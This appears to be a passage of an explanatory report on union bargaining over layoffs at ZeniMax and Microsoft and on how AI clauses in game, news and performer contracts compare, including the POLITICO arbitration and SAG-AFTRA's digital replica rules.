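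### What happened at the bargaining table

The ZeniMax testers' union met the company on July 22 to bargain over the effects of the layoffs. By the union's account, several members described what losing their jobs had meant to them, and the union asked why the company had not offered a voluntary separation plan first. It also raised the payment of bonuses, complained that people had lost access to game tokens, and cited the contract's 48-hour rule.

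The sharpest dispute was over details the union had requested about the layoffs. The company's chair reportedly insisted that the contract didn't require the company to supply them. That is a poor answer, because labor law requires employers to provide relevant information whether or not the contract does. ZeniMax sent a proposal that evening, which the union acknowledged addressed some of its concerns.

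The units without contracts had more to settle. On July 29 they asked for laid-off members to return to full-time jobs, but the company wanted only "something that would not extend long term," according to CWA District 2-13's *CWA/ZeniMax QA Effects Bargaining Update* (2026). The company said it was "disappointed" by the union's offer and thought the two sides were too far apart.

On August 6 the union presented a new proposal limited to the effects on people who had lost their jobs. CWA District 2-13's *CWA/ZeniMax QA Effects Bargaining Update* says the company responded with "significant cuts." Two lawyers and a human resources executive represented the company, and no studio leaders attended. The two sides planned to meet again on August 12, but there is no known public account of a final settlement. All these reports come from the union, so they leave out any reasons the company gave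 for its offers.

### The charges against Microsoft

The CWA also filed a charge with the NLRB against Bethesda Game Studios on May 7, 2026, two months before the layoffs, so the layoffs cannot have started that dispute. The NLRB's *Bethesda Game Studios, a studio of ZeniMax Media, Inc* (2026) lists allegations of bad-faith bargaining, withholding information and changing terms without agreement. The case was still open on June 9.

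The main charge over the layoffs followed on July 15. It covers Microsoft, ZeniMax and several units, including QA, and adds an allegation of coercion. The NLRB's *Microsoft, Xbox, ZeniMax Media, Inc., id Software, Bethesda Game Studios* (2026) showed it as open on August 6. The union filed another charge on August 5 about id Software, alleging bad-faith bargaining, unilateral changes, and coercive rules and statements. The NLRB's *Microsoft, Xbox, ZeniMax Media, Inc., and id Software* (2026) showed that case as still open on October 30. There is no known ruling on any of the three charges.

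All three charges include the category "Repudiation/Modification of Contract," but the NLRB also uses that category for unilateral changes, so it doesn't necessarily mean that an employer was accused of breaking a contract. Bethesda Game Studios, for example, had no contract to repudiate.

In Aftermath's *Unions File Unfair Labor Complaints Against Microsoft*, a CWA spokesperson made the union's central claim, that management had to bargain over the layoff decision itself, and not only its effects, before laying anyone off "during the status quo period." This period runs from a union's recognition to its first contract, and during it an employer generally may not change working conditions on its own.

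Microsoft could cite *First National Maintenance* and argue that closing projects and restructuring a division are business decisions, much like ending the nursing home contract in that case. The union could answer that many of the people it lost worked on games Microsoft is still making, so these were ordinary staffing cuts. The union's claim fits Bethesda Game Studios better than the testers, whose contract expressly leaves layoffs to management. A first contract can therefore weaken a union's legal case against a layoff while guaranteeing better terms afterward.

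Neither Aftermath's nor Engadget's report of the July charge includes a reply from Microsoft. Microsoft's position appears mainly in the union's bargaining notes, where the company defended its offers and disputed its duty to provide information. A quick ruling is unlikely, since Aftermath reported a "historic" backlog at the NLRB, which had gone nearly a year without enough members to decide cases.

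### Did AI cause the layoffs?

No public evidence shows that AI took over the work of the people ZeniMax laid off. In its 2025 notice to Wisconsin, the company blamed "the indefinite shelving of a project and other business priority changes" and did not mention AI. The 2026 cuts were part of a restructuring of Xbox, according to *Xbox confirms plans to cut 3,200 jobs over the next year* (Holt, 2026).

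The union hasn't blamed AI tools for the cuts. At the July rallies, workers blamed "corporate greed" (Klimentov, 2026, *ZeniMax workers rally to save ‘spirit of the studio' after Microsoft cuts*). The QA bargaining committee blamed bad management decisions. The Bethesda union complained that it had lost "dozens of programmers, artists, designers and testers" in the cuts, while Microsoft's "14 layers of management" were unaffected (GamesRadar+, *Fallout and Elder Scrolls union*).

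There is a better case that AI spending put pressure on the budget. Microsoft forecast $175 billion in capital spending for 2026, almost all of it for AI data centers and chips. In October it offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees, including Xbox staff. Output Lag's *Xbox staff are among 60,000 Microsoft employees offered a buyout* (2026) called the offer the clearest sign yet of where the money was coming from. This is the outlet's inference about the buyouts, not the July layoffs. Before the July cuts, CWA vice president Frank Arace made a related complaint that Microsoft could afford to keep its Xbox teams but chose to spend the money elsewhere.

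Even if the inference is right, the AI article in the testers' contract would be of little use, because a data center doesn't affect testers' work just by using money that might have paid their salaries.

Managers may have expected AI to make up for some of the lost staff. Veneto told Aftermath that some Blizzard teams had felt "the push to use more AI." But nobody outside the company knows whether such expectations affected the number of layoffs. In July the union's units without contracts described heavy workloads for the remaining staff and asked members to watch for contractor job listings that resembled their old jobs. Those complaints suggest that, at least in the first weeks, the union was worried about other people, rather than AI, taking over the work, though they don't rule out automation later.

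Proving that AI caused the layoffs would not help the testers much. When workers are laid off, the AI article provides only for bargaining over the impacts, which Article 27 already requires whatever the cause.

### What a union can do about layoffs

The union can't stop layoffs under these contracts. Consultants paid to help employers resist union campaigns commonly say this of unions in general, and they have an interest in saying it. But even Windows Central, in a sympathetic report, conceded that a union is no "silver bullet" against layoffs.

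The union replies that it can change the terms of layoffs. In CWA's *Union Video Game Workers Fight for Rights Amidst Xbox Layoffs*, Mike Davis, the vice president for District 2-13, promised to demand bargaining over severance, vendor contracts, recall and moves into open jobs. Davis argued that workers without a union have to accept whatever management gives them. The reply has some merit for the ZeniMax testers, because the company cannot cut their notice or severance before April 2028 without the union's agreement. It is harder to say how much extra money the union won them, because that depends on what Microsoft would have paid anyway.

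CWA president Cummings went further and said that members had "the power and protection of union membership" with or without a contract. The fact that some ZeniMax Online workers stayed on the payroll in 2025 supports that view. Bethesda's Montreal staff, who had a union but no contract, are a counterexample. GamesRadar+'s *Unconscionable* reported the union's claim that management told those laid off in 2026 to expect the legal minimum severance and to lose their health insurance immediately. CWA Canada is challenging those layoffs under Canadian law, so the comparison with the American units is imperfect. But the Montreal workers were still bargaining for terms that the ZeniMax testers already had in writing.

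## How do these terms compare with what other workers have won?

The AI clauses at ZeniMax and Blizzard fall somewhere in the middle of what American unions have won. They give workers more than a chance to discuss AI with management, but they are weaker than the protections of some journalists, whose employers promised not to lay them off because of AI. Video game performers have a different kind of protection. A studio generally needs their permission to copy their voices, and it has to pay them for using the copies.

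| What workers get | Who has it | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Software staff at The New York Times | Adopt a tool over the union's objections |
| Notice and bargaining | ZeniMax testers, Blizzard staff, POLITICO journalists | Adopt a tool once bargaining ends |
| Consent and pay | Video game performers | Use synthetic voices that nobody can identify |
| Limits on use | Journalists at POLITICO, The New Republic and Ziff Davis | Use AI within those limits |
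| Job guarantees | Journalists at TIME and The New Republic | Cut jobs for other reasons |

### Contracts that promise only a discussion

An AI clause can give a union almost nothing. In its *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Harvard University rejected a union's request for an AI article and offered different terms. Harvard could use AI "in its sole discretion," and the union could raise concerns at a labor-management committee. The university would bargain over AI's effects only "to the extent required by the National Labor Relations Act," the federal law that already governs bargaining at private employers.

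The union would therefore gain no new bargaining right, and it would have to withdraw its own proposals. Accepting the words "sole discretion" would probably also end any claim it might have to bargain over the decision to adopt a tool. Harvard University's second *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence*, from 2026, has nearly the same terms. Neither memo names the union or is signed, so they show what Harvard offered but not whether any union accepted it.

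The New York Times Tech Guild is the closest comparison for Microsoft's programmers and designers. Its members are the engineers, designers, analysts and managers who build the newspaper's websites and apps. It belongs to the NewsGuild, the CWA's union for journalists and other media workers. New York Times Guild's *Let's build the future of journalism together* dates the Tech Guild's first contract to December 2024, after a three-year fight. The members had gone on strike for eight days. According to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, the contract created a committee "to discuss the potential impact" of generative AI, and the committee meets twice a year if the union asks.

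In May 2026 the union filed two grievances and an unfair labor practice charge against the Times. It alleged that managers were using AI to monitor its members' performance and had not notified the union, according to Flood (2026) in *New York Times accused of deploying AI surveillance on tech staff*. A right to two meetings a year would be a weak basis for that complaint, so the union presumably relied on other parts of its contract. The Times disputed the union's account, Fox News reported in *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. In the same report, Jim Luttrell, who chairs the separate newsroom unit, said managers agreed with the union about what the protections should be but didn't want to "put it in a contract."

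The CWA's contract with the telephone company Frontier Communications in California, ratified late in 2025, is harder to classify. CWA announced that it includes "a structure for addressing the implementation of artificial intelligence tools" and reduces outsourcing to contractors. The structure could be a committee like the one at the Times or a duty to bargain like the one at ZeniMax, and the union's statement that workers now have "a seat at the table" would fit either.

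### What happened when POLITICO skipped the bargaining

CWA counts 58 NewsGuild contracts with language on AI. An early one covers FT Specialist, a division of the Financial Times. Nieman Lab reported that the company must discuss new technology with the union in advance, and that the union can bargain "expeditiously" over its effects. The ZeniMax testers have similar terms.

The news outlet POLITICO's contract, ratified in 2024, is stricter. The company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet POLITICO's ethical standards and have human oversight.

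POLITICO's union, the PEN Guild, took the company to arbitration over two AI products. Live Summaries produced coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and vice presidential debate, and Capitol AI Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers that cited journalists' work. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports the arbitrator's finding that POLITICO had put the summaries high on its homepage without human editing and left factual errors uncorrected. The arbitrator also found that no editor had reviewed the Report-Builder's reports, which contained "glaring errors," and that the company had introduced both products without proper notice or an opportunity to bargain.

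The union first filed grievances in August 2024 and won fifteen months later, when the arbitrator ruled on November 26, 2025. The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In 2026, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*, POLITICO agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to bring back the summaries. The wording suggests that the Report-Builder had stayed in use until then, so a company that breaks a notice clause may be able to keep using its tool for well over a year.

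The accounts of the ruling come from the union, but management did not contest the result. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) printed a statement in which POLITICO's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and added, "we do not plan on being left behind."

The ZeniMax testers could make the same argument about notice. The quality argument would be harder for them, because their contract has no human review rule and a bad test case inside a studio would not cause public embarrassment. That argument may also weaken as AI improves. The arbitrator, who was judging products from 2024, wrote that AI, as POLITICO had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output." A more accurate product might satisfy him on that point, but POLITICO would still have to give notice and bargain.

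Unions in other newsrooms are making similar claims. Those at several McClatchy newspapers, including the Miami Herald and the Sacramento Bee, filed grievances over a tool that repackages reporters' stories for particular audiences and keeps their bylines. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the unions accuse the company of ignoring contract clauses that require advance notice of major technology.

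### Consent and pay for video game performers

SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and other performers, represents the people who provide voices and movement for game characters. Its members went on strike against major game companies in July 2024, mainly over AI. The union suspended the strike on June 11, 2025, two days after reaching a tentative deal. On July 9, 95 percent of those voting approved it, according to The Star's *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* (2025). ScreenHub's *SAG-AFTRA has ratified its 2025 Video Game Agreement* lists Activision Productions, a Microsoft business, among the companies covered, so it has to follow the agreement's rules for its performers while it bargains under different rules with its testers.

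The agreement runs until October 31, 2028. It mainly covers digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of particular performers that can give new performances in their place. Ordinary production work, such as removing noise or adjusting pitch, doesn't count as making a replica.

A studio needs a performer's written consent before it uses their replica. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that the performer must sign specifically for this and receive a "reasonably specific description" of the use. The description must mention any profanity or slurs and disclose whether the replica will generate speech during play. Actors care about live generation because nobody can know in advance what the character will say in their voice.

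When a studio first hires a performer, it usually can't ask for consent to use the replica in future games. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* suggests that this rule may keep performers from feeling pressured to agree. For franchises, however, a studio can ask at the start if it describes the planned use. Consent lasts after a performer's death unless the performer limited it.

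A performer earns a session fee for every 300 lines generated with their voice replica, with a line averaging ten words. If a studio generated 9,000 words of dialogue, the performer would earn three session fees. A grunt or a monster noise also counts as a line.

Speech generated during play costs more, at least 7.5 times the union's minimum rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. In a comparison of proposals that SAG-AFTRA published in March 2025, both sides had accepted five times the minimum, but the union wanted the payment every year and the employers wanted to pay once. For a game that stayed online for two years, the union's version would have paid ten times the minimum. The employers' last offer before the deal, which appears in SAG-AFTRA's *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), raised the figure to 7.5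 times the minimum, with no annual payment.

The studio must also send the performer a report within 90 days of a game's release. The report must list the characters that used the replica and explain how the studio calculated the pay. Without it, the performer would have to play the whole game and guess which lines were synthetic. The Microsoft contracts have no comparable reporting rule.

Performers can also suspend consent during a strike, so a studio cannot keep producing new dialogue in their voices. The exception is a replica already built into a game to generate speech during play.

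### Where the performers' protection runs out

SAG-AFTRA lost an important argument over what counts as a replica. It wanted a studio's own records, such as the actor's contract, to settle whose performance a replica came from. The employers insisted that the result be "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer, and their wording prevailed. Playing a known character can count as being identifiable, but the union had warned in March that most of its members play characters nobody would recognize as them. Movement performers also worried because studios almost always blend their work with other people's.

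Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) concludes that a studio could apparently use a performer's likeness to generate a performance without triggering the rules if the result wasn't identifiable. The law firm adds that the missing definition could lead to disputes with the union.

Different terms apply when a studio builds a replica from outside material, such as a podcast interview, or by typing a performer's name into a generative AI system. In March the employers had wanted to exclude publicly available recordings, which the union said would make the protection "useless." The final agreement generally requires the performer's consent for these replicas, except when a company the performer has authorized supplies them. It sets minimum pay only for speech generated during play. Performers negotiate their pay for other uses, so a well-known actor may do well, while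 an unknown one may have to accept whatever the studio offers.

The agreement also does not guarantee that a studio will hire people. In their last offer, the employers acknowledged the "potential impact on employment" when generative AI replaces performers, but they did not offer to limit that impact. They also proposed that an arbitrator could award only money. If that limit is in the final contract, a performer whose voice a studio had misused could win compensation but not an order to remove the voice from the game.

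### Why testers cannot make the same bargain

A studio that wants a particular actor's voice can license it only from that actor. But software that writes test cases doesn't have to resemble any tester, and players can't recognize a programmer in generated code. An American employer also generally owns what its staff write on the job, so a studio usually doesn't need programmers' permission to train a tool on their old code.

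Performers also get help from state law, while testers have no equivalent. California's AB 2602 voids some contract terms that let a company replace a performer's work with a replica. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the law applies when the contract doesn't reasonably describe the use and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. It doesn't set pay for replicas, so SAG-AFTRA still had to win that through bargaining.

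The way performers are paid also makes a deal easier to write. Studios already pay many of them by the session, so the union could count 300 synthetic lines as one more session. Testers earn an hourly wage, so if software starts handling half of a tester's cases, the studio has no existing fee to pay, and the main issue is whether the tester keeps the job.

Some staff could still bargain over the use of their work as training data. CWA reports that workers on the podcast *Snap Judgment* won intellectual property rights, including protection against transfers of their work to AI models. A similar clause might suit Blizzard's writers and artists, but it would do little for testers, because the studio could buy a tool trained on somebody else's work.

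### What the Writers Guild added in 2026

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, won its first AI terms after a strike in 2023. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and they had to disclose when material they gave writers was written by AI. They also could not treat AI text as source material, a practice that might have reduced a writer's credit and pay. The terms left open whether writers' existing work could be used to train AI, but the law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that the guild kept the ability to challenge such use.

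The next contract took effect on May 2, 2026, and lasts four years. According to the WGA's summary, it keeps the 2023 protections and adds a requirement that companies notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers.

That is a modest gain for a union with the writers' bargaining power. Under this rule, the studio has to discuss payment but doesn't have to pay or get the writers' consent. The ZeniMax testers' right to bargain is stronger than a right to request a discussion, but it covers AI's effects on their work, not the sale of that work as training data.

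### Promises not to cut jobs

NewsGuild contracts have the strongest job protections. At the magazine The New Republic, staff may use generative AI as "a complementary tool" but not as the primary means of creating editorial work. The company also can't use AI to justify layoffs, fill vacant positions or reduce union members' pay. Without the rule on vacancies, the company could wait for people to leave and then give their work to software.

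TIME's contract, ratified on May 11, 2026, also bars layoffs due to AI. The magazine must give 14 days' notice of new AI technology and hold AI tools to its editorial standards, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY–represented journalists at TIME win new contract* (2026). Of the just over 50 journalists in the unit, 94 percent had signed a pledge to strike. The layoff ban probably cost TIME less than it would cost Microsoft, because Microsoft's Blizzard contracts alone cover far more people.

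Some other news contracts let AI eliminate jobs but offer the affected workers a transfer with training, or extra severance if they leave. The digital publisher Ziff Davis must label AI-generated content that appears in publications carrying union members' bylines. The labels are meant for readers, but they also show the union where the company is using AI. The ZeniMax testers may have to learn this from a notice or discover it for themselves.

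A ban on AI layoffs helps only if the union can show that AI was the cause. A publisher that loses advertising revenue and buys an AI tool in the same year can blame layoffs on the lost revenue. Even TIME's wording would probably not have protected the ZeniMax testers' jobs, since AI is not known to have caused their layoffs. A limit on layoffs for any reason would have helped them more, but it would have been much harder to win.

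It is difficult to say how common each kind of clause is. Kresge (2025) reviewed over 500 agreements for *Negotiating Tech* and collected provisions from more than 175 of them. Because the inventory covers workplace technology in general, including clauses that long predate generative AI, that share of roughly a third can't be read as the share of union contracts with AI protections.

The NewsGuild's count of contracts with AI language has grown from "more than three dozen" to the 58 that CWA now reports. Unions are also pushing more for the stronger clauses. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* reported that unions in contract talks were prioritizing language against mass layoffs caused by AI and against overly broad surveillance.
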